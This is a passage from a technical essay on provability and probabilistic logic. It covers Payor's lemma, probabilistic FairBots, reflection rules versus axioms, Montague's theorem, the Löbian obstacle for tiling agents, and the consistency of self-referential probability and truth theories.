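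- ⊢ □₁(□F→F)→p(A₁) > x, and likewise with y for the second agent and z for the third.
- If p(A₁) > x, p(A₂) > y and p(A₃) > z, then F, as a theorem.

Together these give ⊢ □(□F→F)→F, so the lemma gives ⊢ F.

The laws of probability determine how large w can be. The agents fail to cooperate with probabilities below 1−x, 1−y and 1−z, so the probability that at least one fails is below their sum, 3−x−y−z. The probability that all three cooperate is therefore above x+y+z−2, which is 0.7 when x, y and z are all 0.9. If the failures were independent, this bound would rise to 0.729. Without independence, the bound for ten agents at 0.9 is 0.

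Distribution causes this loss too, but unlike the slack in Armstrong's version of Löb's proof, it doesn't harm the self-referential part. We add up the errors once, when we go from the separate agents to F, and the lemma then treats F as a single sentence.

The first condition can require a form of introspection that Nec and RM do not supply. Suppose an agent cooperates whenever its trust passes the threshold, unless a random fault occurs. To conclude that the agent will probably cooperate, the system must also assign a high probability to the agent's trust passing the threshold.

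Demski replied that the conclusion is also weaker than before. If the system proves E and we think its theorems are true, we can expect the agents to cooperate. If it proves only that E is probable, we also have to think its probabilities are good.

### Are the two assumptions consistent?

The two assumptions alone are consistent, because we can give every sentence probability 1. But a sensible theory should also give contradictions probability 0 and include a law for adding probabilities, and Demski left open whether all these principles are consistent together.

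Kumar uses Christiano's logic of approximate self-knowledge. This logic is consistent, so deriving Nec and RM in it would answer the question. Kumar assumes that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when it is a theorem. To derive Nec, Kumar starts from a theorem A, infers that □A has probability 1, and concludes that □A is also a theorem.

Demski objected that this correspondence is false. The counterexample is a sentence L that is equivalent to p(L) < 1. If the probability of L were below 1, a reasoner in Christiano's logic would be certain that it is below 1, and so would be certain of L. The probability of L would then be 1, a contradiction. The probability of L is therefore 1, which makes L false. A system whose theorems are all true does not prove L, even though L has probability 1.

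The objection is correct, and it undermines Kumar's derivation of both rules. Kumar has since called the post's framing confused. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes the lemma as "possibly having a probabilistic generalization".

We can settle the matter without Christiano's logic by building models in stages. Keep the whole numbers fixed throughout, and let only p change:

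- At stage 0, every sentence has probability 0.
- At each later stage, p(A) is 1 if A was true at the previous stage, and 0 otherwise.

Every theorem is true from some stage on. To see this, we go through a proof line by line:

- The axioms of arithmetic are true at every stage. The laws of probability are true from stage 1 on, because exactly one of A and ¬A was true at the previous stage, and so on.
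- If A is true from stage 5 on and A→B from stage 8 on, then B is true from stage 8 on. This covers modus ponens.
- If A is true from stage 5 on, then p(A) = 1 is true from stage 6 on. This covers Demski's first assumption.
- If A→B is true from stage 5 on, then p(A) ≤ p(B) is true from stage 6 on, because whenever A was true at the previous stage, so was B. This covers the second.

A proof has finitely many lines, so all of them are true from some stage on. Since ⊥ is false at every stage, it has no proof, and the system is consistent.

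The stages also show how Payor's lemma differs from Löb's theorem. The table follows three self-referential sentences: Gödel's, the Henkin sentence for a FairBot that plays itself, and one that satisfies the assumption of Payor's lemma.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G↔¬□G | true | false | true | false | keeps alternating |
| H↔□H | false | false | false | false | stays false |
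| E↔□(□E→E) | false | true | true | true | stays true |

The system proves neither G nor ¬G, because neither stays true. H stays false here, but it would stay true if every sentence had probability 1 at stage 0, so the system proves neither H nor ¬H. E becomes true by stage 2, whatever probabilities we start with.

These models prove consistency, but every probability in them is 0 or 1, and K holds from stage 1 on. To show that intermediate probabilities are also consistent, we can let each stage contain several worlds with fixed weights. For a fair lottery with three tickets, we use three worlds, each with weight 1/3 and a different winner. All three share the same p, and the new p(A) is the total weight of the worlds where A was true at the previous stage. The argument works as before, with "true at all three worlds" in place of "true". We can also add the axiom that each ticket wins with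 probability 1/3. At a threshold of 0.6, K then fails as it did for ordinary probabilities, but Payor's lemma holds.

Cieśliński and colleagues had already published a system that satisfies both of Demski's assumptions. It axiomatizes probability for sentences that can mention their own probability. The first assumption is one of its rules. The second follows from that rule and a theorem of the system, the result we saw earlier that B is at least as probable as A whenever A→B has probability 1. They prove the system consistent using the same stages. They collect all sentences that are true from some stage on, extend this collection until it contains exactly one of A and ¬A for every A, and give its members probability 1. This yields a single model, with the ordinary whole numbers, in which all theorems are true. They also prove that the system has no new theorems about numbers.

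### Probabilistic agents cooperate with known defectors

The conditions do not give the group the strategy Kumar describes, "I will only cooperate if there are no defectors". Suppose the first two agents satisfy Critch's condition, with boxes standing for probable belief, and the third is DefectBot.

1. ⊢ ¬E, because E requires DefectBot to cooperate.
2. ⊢ □E→□⊥, by RM, since E implies ⊥.
3. ⊢ ¬□⊥, **by P**, since a contradiction has probability 0.
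4. ⊢ □E→E, by PL from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □₁(□E→E), by Nec from line 4.
6. ⊢ A₁, by the first agent's condition.

The second agent cooperates for the same reason. Both agents know that DefectBot will defect, and they trust the group's belief in cooperation only because the group will never have that belief.

Line 3 is not available for ordinary provability, because Peano Arithmetic does not prove ¬□⊥. A commenter on Critch's post noticed that the agents would cooperate if they could prove that no argument for cooperation exists. The reply was that Löb's theorem rules out such a proof. That reply depends on K and 4, so it fails for probable belief and for provability predicates, such as Rosser's, that make ¬□⊥ provable.

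The general reason, according to Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* (November 2025), is that one can think one's belief about A is very probably accurate without finding A probable. Trust of this kind is easy to obtain when one finds A very improbable. Löb's theorem suggests setting things up so that belief in a good outcome brings it about, while Payor's lemma suggests doing the same with trust. For provability, the two strategies are closely related because trust and belief are equivalent, by Löb's axiom. Demski did not yet know how to get a decision procedure for the probabilistic case.

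One repair is to have the agent cooperate only if it also does not believe ¬E. It then defects when DefectBot is in the group, but a group of such agents no longer satisfies the assumption of Payor's lemma. If they all believe ¬E, they all defect, which makes ¬E true, so the system cannot rule out mutual defection.

Limits on proof length lead to a similar problem. In a comment, Critch expected a version of the lemma with a short limit inside and a longer one outside. Suppose ⊢ □ₖ(□ₘE→E)→E, where each subscript is the maximum number of characters in a proof. Adding a constant number of characters turns an m-character proof of E into a proof of □ₘE→E, so line 2 of the lemma works if k is slightly larger than m. Line 5 works if the proof of □ₘE→E fits within k characters. No step has to verify one proof inside another, so the length e(k) that such verification needs in Critch's bounded version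 of Löb's theorem does not limit the search. However, if k characters are enough to prove that E has no proof within m characters, the agents again cooperate with a known defector.

### Payor's own constructions

Payor's *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) gives five ways to arrange cooperation. Labelling the proofs shows that they need different principles. In the table, A means that the first agent cooperates, B means that the second does, and X is a separate sentence that the agents use to coordinate. A₁ to A₃ are as before.

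| Conditions | Principles in the proof |
|---|---|
| A↔□(A→B) and □A→B | Nec, RE, 4 |
| □(□A→B)→A and □A→B | Nec |
| □X→A, □A→B and X↔□(□X→B) | Nec, RM, 4 |
| each of three agents cooperates if it can prove that its own provable cooperation would make the other two cooperate | Nec, K, 4 |
| □X→A₁, □X→A₂, □X→A₃ and X↔□(□X→(A₁∧A₂∧A₃)) | Nec |

Two of these need even less than Payor's lemma. In the second row, □A→B is a theorem by assumption. Nec gives □(□A→B), so A follows, then □A by Nec, and finally B. The last row works the same way, with X as a trusted leader or process that everyone follows. Both proofs are valid in N, the pure logic of necessitation, so they hold for every provability predicate and for probable belief. Payor warns that a group that relies on one central process can be manipulated if that process does not verify things reliably.

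The proof in the fourth row assumes a normal logic. If the third agent provably cooperates, the proof needs axiom C to combine this with what the first two agents can prove about each other. It then needs axiom 4 to repeat the argument inside the box.

At the end of the post, Payor doubted that the constructions really avoid Löb's theorem, because the same method also proves it. Assume ⊢ □A→A, and take X with X↔□(X→A):

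1. ⊢ X→(□X→□A), **by K**, since X implies □(X→A).
2. ⊢ X→□X, **by 4** and RE, since X is equivalent to □(X→A).
3. ⊢ X→A, by PL from lines 1 and 2 and the assumption.
4. ⊢ □(X→A), by Nec from line 3, and hence ⊢ X.
5. ⊢ A, by modus ponens from lines 3 and 4.

Payor later added that the constructions seem better founded than an approach based on Löb's theorem, but could not explain why. The labels suggest that the difference lies in what the proofs require. Both use the same method, in which X becomes true once we can prove that its truth would be enough. But proving Löb's theorem this way takes K and 4, while the constructions in the second and last rows use only Nec.

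### Payorian FairBots

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post from March 2026, uses one of Payor's conditions to define a new FairBot. This Payorian FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent would cooperate given a proof of its own cooperation:

A↔□(□A→B)

If the opponent is also a Payorian FairBot, then B↔□(□B→A). The post proves mutual cooperation with possible worlds:

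1. Suppose A is false at a world w. Then □A→B is false at some accessible world v, so □A is true and B is false at v.
2. Since B is false at v, □B→A is false at some world u accessible from v, so A is false at u.
3. But □A is true at v, so A is true at u, which is a contradiction.

In the post's interpretation, v is the first player's simulation of the second, and u is the simulated second player's simulation of the first. The argument uses only two such worlds, while a similar argument for the original FairBot needed four and an extra self-referential sentence. A comment under Critch's post gives a similar proof of Payor's lemma itself.

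Arguments with Kripke models presuppose a normal logic, because K holds in all of them. So these proofs do not cover probable belief. A later post, *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026), has an argument that does. It defines betrayal as defecting against a player who provably cooperates, and fairness as defecting only if betrayal by the opponent is possible, which is Payor's condition in other words. In symbols, the argument is:

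1. ⊢ □B→□(□A→B), **by RM**, since B implies □A→B.
2. ⊢ □B→A, by PL from line 1 and the first player's definition. The first player never betrays the second.
3. ⊢ □(□B→A), **by Nec** from line 2.
4. ⊢ B, by the second player's definition.

A follows by exchanging the players. The first two lines also show that a Payorian FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot.

For ordinary provability, the new FairBot behaves exactly like the old one, as *Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) points out. One half of the equivalence needs only K and 4. A comment by Payor gives the main steps:

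1. ⊢ A→□A, by 4 and RE, since A is equivalent to a formula that starts with a box.
2. ⊢ A→□□A, by 4 and line 1.
3. ⊢ A→□B, **by K** from line 2 and A→□(□A→B).
4. ⊢ □B→A, by RM and the definition.

A Payorian FairBot cooperates exactly when its opponent provably cooperates. It therefore cannot be exploited if the system proves only truths. Showing that the original FairBot satisfies the new definition requires Löb's theorem.

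A comment under *Is there only one FairBot?* shows that other fair programs exist. The program defined by A↔□□B cooperates if it can prove that its opponent provably cooperates. It cooperates with itself and cannot be exploited. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against this program, because PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency to show that the program defects against DefectBot.

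With probable belief, even the original and Payorian FairBots behave differently. Against DefectBot, the original FairBot satisfies A↔□B with ⊢ ¬B, so P and RE give ⊢ ¬A, which means this FairBot defects. The Payorian FairBot satisfies A↔□¬□A. In the staged models with probabilities 0 and 1, this A is false at stage 0, then true for two stages, false for two, and so on forever. The system therefore does not determine whether the Payorian FairBot defects against DefectBot. However, the system guarantees that two Payorian FairBots cooperate, which it does not guarantee for two original FairBots.

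A commenter on the March post also proposed a Payorian PrudentBot, which cooperates if it can prove both □A→B and □¬A→¬B, meaning that its opponent would cooperate given a proof that PrudentBot cooperates and would defect given a proof that PrudentBot defects. Against the original FairBot, with B↔□A, the first condition is immediate. The second becomes □¬A→¬□A, which states that Peano Arithmetic does not prove both A and ¬A. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove this about any sentence, so the new PrudentBot defects against FairBot. Assuming consistency in the real world does not help, because the assumption has to hold in the simulated world. The commenter said this seemed "fatal" and took it to be the reason the original PrudentBot uses PA+1.

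This difficulty disappears for probable belief with a threshold of at least 1/2. □¬A→¬□A is then the axiom D, so both conditions are theorems, and PrudentBot and FairBot provably cooperate. But against CooperateBot and DefectBot, PrudentBot again switches back and forth forever in the staged models, so the system does not determine its move against either.

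## Can a reasoner trust its own proofs by a rule when it cannot by an axiom?

A reasoner trusts its own proofs if it treats whatever it can prove as true. The axiom form is the reflection schema T, □A→A for every A. The rule form is the reflection rule: if ⊢ □A, then ⊢ A. For ordinary provability, the rule is harmless in Peano Arithmetic, but the schema makes the theory inconsistent.

### What the rule adds

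If a theory proves □A→A for every A, then by Löb's theorem it proves every A, including ⊥. The single instance □⊥→⊥ is enough.

The rule requires much less than the axiom. Suppose Peano Arithmetic proves □A. Its theorems about which proofs exist are true, so A has a proof. The rule is therefore admissible, meaning that it adds no theorems. But it is not derivable. By the second incompleteness theorem, Peano Arithmetic remains consistent if we add □⊥ as an axiom, and applying the rule to that axiom would give ⊥.

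The rule can still make proofs much shorter. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S equivalent to "S has no proof of at most 10¹⁰⁰ characters". Peano Arithmetic has a short proof of □S:

- If S is false, then S has a proof, so □S holds.
- If S is true, going through all texts of that length would prove it, so again □S holds.

The rule then gives S in one more step. Without the rule, every proof of S has more than 10¹⁰⁰ characters, because a shorter one would prove a falsehood.

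The rule is unsound for probable belief. A system that describes a fair lottery with three tickets proves that each ticket loses with probability 2/3. If the threshold for belief is 0.6, the rule would let us infer that every ticket loses, although one must win.

### Montague's theorem

Since Löb's theorem depends on K and 4, we might hope to keep T by giving up one of them. Richard Montague showed in 1963 that this does not work. If the diagonal lemma applies to the box, T and Nec are inconsistent on their own:

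1. ⊢ G↔¬□G, by the diagonal lemma.
2. ⊢ □G→G, **by T**.
3. ⊢ ¬□G, by PL from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ G, by PL from lines 1 and 3.
5. ⊢ □G, **by Nec** from line 4, which contradicts line 3.

Line 5 applies Nec to a sentence whose proof uses T. As Alexander recounts, Montague concluded that treating necessity as a predicate of sentences means sacrificing "virtually all of modal logic".

T and Nec are compatible if the box is only a modal operator, because both hold in the earlier one-world model, where □A always has the same truth value as A. The sentence G rules out this model, because □G would need both the same truth value as G and the opposite one.

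Replacing T with the reasoner's belief in T does not help much. Alexander cites Richmond Thomason's 1980 result that a reasoner believes everything if it believes arithmetic and all logical truths, satisfies K and 4, and trusts itself in Demski's sense, so that □(□A→A) holds for every A. This happens because the proof of Löb's theorem works within the reasoner's beliefs.

### The Löbian obstacle

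The problem becomes practical when an agent must decide whether to hand over to another agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this case in a 2013 paper, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Their tiling agents approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which can then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The most straightforward way to formalize such agents runs into what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Löbian obstacle.

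Suppose an agent operates the gates of a reservoir. It changes a gate setting only if Peano Arithmetic, together with a description of the reservoir, proves that the new setting is safe. The agent could hand over to a faster successor that uses the same axioms and the same criterion. For a given setting, let D mean that the successor chooses it and let S mean that it is safe. The agent would like to reason as follows:

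1. ⊢ D→□S, from the successor's code.
2. ⊢ □S→S, **by T**.
3. ⊢ D→S, by PL from lines 1 and 2.

By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove line 2 only for settings that it can already prove safe. The reflection rule does not help, because it applies only when □S is a theorem, and line 1 gives □S only on the assumption that the successor chooses the setting. The agent has to approve the successor today, before it knows tomorrow's water level or the successor's proofs. If it could wait until the successor had found a proof, it could check that proof and would not need to trust anyone.

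The reasoner also can't avoid the problem by working out all the proofs in advance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares that explains why. An agent that could predict a successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so an agent has to reason about a smarter successor in abstract terms. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle. They don't expect real agents to act only on formal proofs, but they consider proofs the best available model of abstract reasoning.

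An agent can get line 2 by giving its successor weaker axioms. An agent that uses Peano Arithmetic plus T for provability in Peano Arithmetic can approve a successor that uses Peano Arithmetic alone. That successor can't approve an equally strong successor of its own. Adding T for provability in the extended system gives the first agent another level, but each handover uses up one level. An agent that starts ten levels up can approve a chain of ten successors, each with a weaker system than the one before.

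Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but wrote that they had only partially addressed the underlying puzzles. Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem fails for probabilities suggested another approach. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) pursues it and sketches tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility.

### Proving that a proof will exist

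Payor's May 2025 post *Working through a small tiling result* returns to agents that use proofs and describes a simple puzzle. We either offer a program X some chocolate, or show it the source code of another program Y and ask whether it accepts Y as its successor. X should accept the chocolate and a broad range of successors. But whenever X starts a chain of programs in which each accepts the next, every program in the chain must accept the chocolate.

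Call X good if it meets this last condition. X is then good exactly when it accepts the chocolate and accepts only good successors. The obvious candidate, Bot, accepts the chocolate and accepts Y if there is a proof that Y is good. (As with FairBot, we ignore limits on the search.) From the definitions we get

⊢ good(Bot)↔for every Y, □good(Y)→good(Y)

The right-hand side is T for sentences of the form "Y is good". Payor considers a Y that refuses the chocolate. We can refute good(Y), so good(Bot) implies ¬□⊥. If the theory proved good(Bot), the theory would be inconsistent by Löb's theorem, so Bot does not accept itself.

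Replacing ordinary provability with a weaker box does not help. Let Y be a program that never accepts a successor and accepts the chocolate exactly when there is no proof that Y is good. Then ⊢ good(Y)↔¬□good(Y), so good(Y) is a Gödel sentence. If the theory proved good(Bot), it would prove T for good(Y), and Montague's argument would yield a contradiction using only Nec. The same holds for Kogure and Kurahashi's MNP4 predicates and for probable belief.

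Payor's solution is to change the criterion. Call X good* if it accepts the chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good*. Bot* accepts the chocolate and accepts Y if □good*(Y). It now accepts itself:

1. ⊢ good*(X)↔X accepts the chocolate, and □good*(Y) for every Y that X accepts. This is the definition of good*, which the diagonal lemma makes possible.
2. ⊢ Bot* accepts Y↔□good*(Y), by the definition of Bot*.
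3. ⊢ good*(Bot*), by ordinary logic from lines 1 and 2, since Bot* accepts the chocolate.
4. ⊢ □good*(Bot*), **by Nec** from line 3.

The proof does not use T, K or 4, so it works for every provability predicate. Bot* does not have to prove that its future successors are safe, because each of them will come with a proof.

Accepting other programs can require more. For example, suppose a program accepts the chocolate and accepts only itself as a successor. It is obviously good, because every chain consists of copies of it. But it is good* exactly when it is provably good*, so "this program is good*" is a Henkin sentence. For ordinary provability, the sentence is provable by Löb's theorem, so Bot* accepts the program. For probable belief, the staged models leave Henkin sentences undecided, so Bot* is not guaranteed to accept even this program.

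Bot* also accepts the original Bot, which does not accept itself. This requires a proof that whenever Y is provably good, it is provably good*, and Payor's proof of that also uses Löb's theorem. A commenter worried that the definition of good* has many solutions and that Bot* would distrust agents built on a different one, but withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent. K and 4 therefore help Bot* to trust other agents, even though they made it impossible for Bot to trust itself.

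Payor credits a LessWrong user called Giles with proposing the idea 13 years earlier. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, an older post, quotes a program by Wei Dai that accepts Y if Peano Arithmetic proves both that Y always accepts the chocolate and that Y accepts only successors that the program itself accepts. This program is Bot* described differently, because Bot* accepts exactly the successors that are provably good*.

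When Bot* accepts a particular successor Y, the theory proves that Y accepts the chocolate, so Bot* needs no reflection. For a successor Z that Y may accept later, Bot* has proved only that there will be a proof that Z accepts the chocolate. Bot* would need T to conclude that Z does accept it. We can draw that conclusion from outside the proof system if we trust the system, and Payor notes that good* implies good if the system is sound.

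Bot* rejects some successors that we would accept on the same grounds. For example, it rejects a program that accepts Y if there is a proof that a proof of good*(Y) exists. To approve this program, Bot* would have to prove □□good*(Y)→□good*(Y) for every Y. If Y refuses the chocolate, this becomes □□⊥→□⊥, and by Löb's theorem a theory that proves it also proves □⊥. The rule "if ⊢ □□A then ⊢ □A" is admissible in Peano Arithmetic, but Bot* has to prove the implication.

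Payor suspects that the underlying problem is proof length, since the original Bot needs one proof of a fixed length to show that future proofs of any length can be trusted. Trust in proofs of limited length is possible because Peano Arithmetic can prove □ₖA→A for any particular A and k in the same way as □ₖ⊥→⊥, by checking every text of up to k characters. Payor calls the present solution brittle and would like a theory in which this kind of trust arises by itself.

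### Exempting T from necessitation

An engineer who trusts Peano Arithmetic can use T to reason about an agent without assuming that the agent can use T too. Alexander's rule of global necessitation formalizes this by restricting Nec to sentences proved from global axioms, which the agent accepts, without using any local axioms.

In Alexander's first example, K, 4 and the axioms of Peano Arithmetic are global, and T is local. This blocks line 5 of Montague's argument, because line 4 depends on T. The system proves both G and ¬□G, so G is a truth that the reasoner does not believe.

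To show that no other contradiction arises, Alexander gives the box a meaning that makes all the axioms true. Let S₀ be a theory whose only rule is modus ponens. It contains the axioms of Peano Arithmetic, K, 4, and □A for every logical truth A, plus each of these with any number of boxes in front. Let □A mean that S₀ proves A.

- K is true, because S₀ has modus ponens.
- 4 is true, because if S₀ proves A, it also proves □A. It can put a box on each axiom used in the proof and then apply K.
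- An axiom with a box in front is true, because S₀ proves its own axioms.
- So all axioms of S₀ are true of the whole numbers, and everything it proves is true as well. This is T.

T is true here because the box refers to S₀, which does not contain T. If we applied Nec to T, the box would have to refer to a theory that contains T for its own theorems.

Alexander defends the restriction by arguing that a reasoner can follow our proof of A and come to believe A only if it accepts the axioms we used. John Myhill had proposed a different restriction in 1960, allowing Nec only for purely arithmetical sentences. Alexander's counterexample uses Goodstein's theorem, an arithmetical truth that Peano Arithmetic does not prove. Suppose someone knows only what Peano Arithmetic proves, and we take as axioms both Goodstein's theorem and the statement that this person does not know it. Myhill's rule applies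 to the theorem because it is arithmetical, so we can infer that the person does know it, which contradicts the second axiom. Global necessitation avoids the contradiction if both axioms are local.

Making T local does not resolve every paradox. In the surprise examination, students know that an exam will take place on one of the next few days and that they will not know the day in advance. Alexander notes that the usual formal version is inconsistent even without T. Assuming that the students know the exam will surprise them is also a problem, because someone with inconsistent knowledge knows everything and cannot be surprised. Following Kritchman and Raz, Alexander weakens the surprise axiom to "either the exam is a surprise, or the students know a contradiction". The weakened axiom can stay global as long as T is local.

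In this setting, a machine that knows only truths cannot know both its exact code and that everything it knows is true. Alexander constructs one that knows its code but not its own truthfulness. Earlier, Timothy Carlson had constructed one that knows it is truthful and knows that it has some code, but not which code. Knowledge is a modal operator here, so the diagonal lemma does not initially apply to it. But once the machine knows its code, arithmetic can express what it knows, and Montague's argument applies again.

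### The same choice for truth

A similar problem arises in theories of truth. Let True be a predicate of sentences, and let λ be the liar sentence, with ⊢ λ↔¬True(λ). The axioms A→True(A) and True(A)→A together imply that True(λ) is equivalent to λ, and therefore to ¬True(λ).

The rule forms are "if ⊢ A then ⊢ True(A)" and "if ⊢ True(A) then ⊢ A". They only require that the theory prove neither λ nor ¬λ. If it proved λ, the first rule would give True(λ), which contradicts λ. If it proved ¬λ, the equivalence would give True(λ), and the second rule would then give λ, which contradicts ¬λ.

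Friedman and Sheard's system, FS, has both rules. In its usual modern form, it adds them to Peano Arithmetic along with axioms for the logical vocabulary. Under these axioms, ¬A is true exactly when A is not true, A∧B is true exactly when A and B are both true, and "every number has property F" is true exactly when F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on are all true. Given the negation axiom, the schemas A→True(A) and True(A)→A imply each other, so FS cannot include either without becoming inconsistent.

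The staged models from the discussion of Payor's lemma show that FS is consistent. No sentence counts as true at stage 0, and at every later stage True(A) holds exactly when A held at the stage before. The first rule holds for the same reason Nec did. The second holds because if True(A) holds from stage 6 on, then A holds from stage 5 on.

FS is consistent, but Vann McGee proved in 1985 that theories of truth such as FS are ω-inconsistent. A theory is ω-inconsistent if, for some property F, it proves F(1), F(2), F(3) and so on for every particular number, but also proves that some number lacks F. No contradiction follows, because a proof can use only finitely many of these theorems, but the theorems cannot all be true of the ordinary whole numbers.

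The proof uses a variant of the liar sentence. For any sentence S, let True¹(S) be True(S), True²(S) be True(True(S)), and so on. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence M equivalent to "for some n, Trueⁿ(M) fails".

1. Suppose M is false. Then Trueⁿ(M) holds for every n. In particular, M is true according to the predicate.
2. True²(M), True³(M) and so on also hold, so each of the sentences True¹(M), True²(M) and so on is true according to the predicate.
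3. By the axiom for "every", so is the sentence "Trueⁿ(M) holds for every n". This sentence is equivalent to ¬M, so ¬M is true according to the predicate.
4. M and ¬M cannot both be true, by the axiom for negation. So the supposition fails, and ⊢ M.
5. Applying the first rule again and again gives ⊢ True¹(M), ⊢ True²(M) and so on.

FS therefore proves Trueⁿ(M) for each particular n, but by line 4 it also proves that Trueⁿ(M) fails for some n. In the staged models, there is such a failure at every stage, but the first n at which it occurs increases with the stage. It is 8 at stage 7 and 9 at stage 8.

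This defect affects only sentences that contain True. The stages never change the numbers, so whatever FS proves about numbers alone is true. The defect would matter for an agent that used True to define what makes a successor trustworthy. Such an agent might prove, for each generation separately, that it is trustworthy, and also prove that some generation is not.

### Are Löb-safe logics safe?

Ahrenbach keeps Nec unrestricted and changes the axioms. The standard logic of knowledge, S5, has K, T, Nec and axiom 5, ¬□A→□¬□A, which together give axiom 4. KD45, the standard logic of belief, has D and 4 in place of T. Ahrenbach argues that both "crash" for agents that can form self-referential sentences, because such agents satisfy Löb's theorem. In S5, T then implies that the agent knows every sentence. In KD45, D gives ¬□⊥, from which □⊥ follows by Löb's theorem.

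As modal logics, S5 and KD45 are consistent, because the one-world model satisfies both. The inconsistency therefore depends on whether the language contains sentences like Löb's, and Ahrenbach gives two reasons to think it should. People can understand sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2", and game theorists already define common knowledge self-referentially, using a sentence C equivalent to "A, and everybody knows C".

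Ahrenbach's second reason is weak. In the one-world model, C can have the same truth value as A. But when A is false, Löb's sentence L, with L↔(□L→A), cannot have a truth value there, because it would be equivalent to its own negation. A logic can therefore allow the self-reference in common knowledge without allowing the kind that causes the crash. The first reason is better, at least for agents that treat knowledge as a predicate of sentences and know enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma.

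S5 and KD45 fail for these agents, and we don't need Löb's theorem to show it. Montague's argument refutes S5 using only T and Nec. KD45 fails because RE, 4 and D already conflict, as we saw for provability predicates.

This matters for Ahrenbach's two replacements, which he calls Löb-safe because they drop axiom 4 and so block the proof of Löb's theorem. They have separate operators for knowledge, □, and belief, B. Knowledge keeps K, T and Nec, while belief has K and D. Whatever the agent knows, it also believes. Each logic then adds one further condition on belief:

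- **Reasonable Belief:** BA→¬B¬□A. If the agent believes A, it does not believe that it fails to know A.
- **Supported Belief:** BA→¬□¬□A. If the agent believes A, it does not know that it fails to know A.

Both logics are consistent without self-reference. With it, T and Nec for knowledge make both inconsistent, by Montague's argument. Dropping T would not save them. Supported Belief follows from Reasonable Belief, because the agent believes whatever it knows, so one derivation covers both logics:

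1. ⊢ □G→BG, since knowledge implies belief.
2. ⊢ BG→¬□¬□G, **by Supported Belief**.
3. ⊢ □G→□¬□G, by RM, since ⊢ G↔¬□G.
4. ⊢ ¬□G, by PL from lines 1, 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ G, by PL from line 4 and the equivalence.
6. ⊢ □G, **by Nec** from line 5, which contradicts line 4.

Lines 1 and 2 combine into □G→¬□¬□G, the contrapositive of □¬□G→¬□G. Ahrenbach points out that the latter formula is an instance of T. The contradiction requires no other instance of T.

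Alexander's method repairs both logics. We make T and the condition on belief local, and keep the other axioms global. The global axioms are consistent with self-reference because they hold in the staged models if both operators mean True. Let □A and BA both mean that the global axioms, closed under Nec, prove A. T is true for the same reason as before. Reasonable Belief is true because if the global axioms prove A, they also prove □A and, since they are consistent, do not prove ¬□A.

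## How far can a probabilistic reasoner trust itself?

A reasoner must know what its beliefs are before it can trust them. Axiom 4 supplies this knowledge for ordinary provability. For probable belief, introspection holds as an inference rule, but adding it as an axiom leads to a contradiction.

### Introspection as a rule and as an axiom

Let □A mean that the reasoner gives A a probability of at least c, for a threshold c above 1/2. The rule form of introspection, "if ⊢ □A then ⊢ □□A", is Nec applied to the theorem □A. The axiom form, 4 (□A→□□A), fails for Gödel's sentence G, where ⊢ G↔¬□G, as we saw with the probabilistic version of Löb's proof. If 4 held for G, then by RE a reasoner that believed G would believe both □G and ¬□G, contradicting D. So ⊢ ¬□G and hence ⊢ G, but Nec then gives ⊢ □G, which contradicts ⊢ ¬□G.

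Kogure and Kurahashi showed that a provability predicate can have both 4 and D if it lacks RE. A coherent reasoner satisfies RE, because it gives equivalent sentences the same probability, so it must give up 4. This is why Armstrong's introspection principle needs some slack. The players in Harsanyi's type spaces can have exact introspection only because no sentence in their language refers to its own probability.

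Negative introspection, ¬□A→□¬□A, also leads to a contradiction. Applied to G, where ⊢ G↔¬□G, it gives ¬□G→□¬□G, which RE reduces to ¬□G→□G. So ⊢ □G, and hence ⊢ ¬G. Nec then gives ⊢ □¬G, which contradicts ⊢ □G by D.

Cieśliński and colleagues prove both results for c = 1. They note that the last step in the proof of the first result applies Nec to a sentence whose proof uses 4, which is legitimate only if 4 is an axiom. The proof therefore leaves open whether 4 could be true of a reasoner that is not certain of it. Alexander treated T this way, as true of the reasoner but exempt from necessitation.

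### Reflection with open intervals

In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that reasoners with almost exact introspection exist. They replaced truth with probability because, by Alfred Tarski's theorem, the liar sentence rules out a truth predicate with True(A)↔A for every A. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

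The language has a symbol p for the reasoner's own probabilities. We write P for the probabilities the reasoner actually assigns, described from outside the language. For example, P(p(A) < 0.3) is the probability the reasoner assigns to the sentence "my probability for A is below 0.3".

P is coherent if we can assign weights to the models of the language so that P(A) is the total weight of the models where A is true. According to *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, the draft offered three conditions as sufficient for coherence: P(A) = P(A∧B)+P(A∧¬B), tautologies have probability 1, and contradictions have probability 0. Readers suspected that these conditions don't guarantee that equivalent sentences have the same probability, and they were right. A reasoner could use one probability function for sentences that begin with "it is raining" and another for all other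 sentences. The conditions still hold, because A, A∧B and A∧¬B begin in the same way, but "it is raining and cold" can be more probable than "it is cold and raining". So we have to assume a version of RE here too.

We might want the reasoner to know its probabilities exactly, so that

a < P(A) < b if and only if P(a < p(A) < b) = 1

for every A and all rational numbers a and b. No coherent P satisfies this. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S with ⊢ S↔p(S) < 1. If P(S) is below 1, the reasoner is certain that p(S) < 1, and therefore certain of S. If P(S) is 1, the reasoner is certain that p(S) < 1, and by the "if" direction P(S) is below 1.

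Christiano and his coauthors keep only the other direction, the reflection principle:

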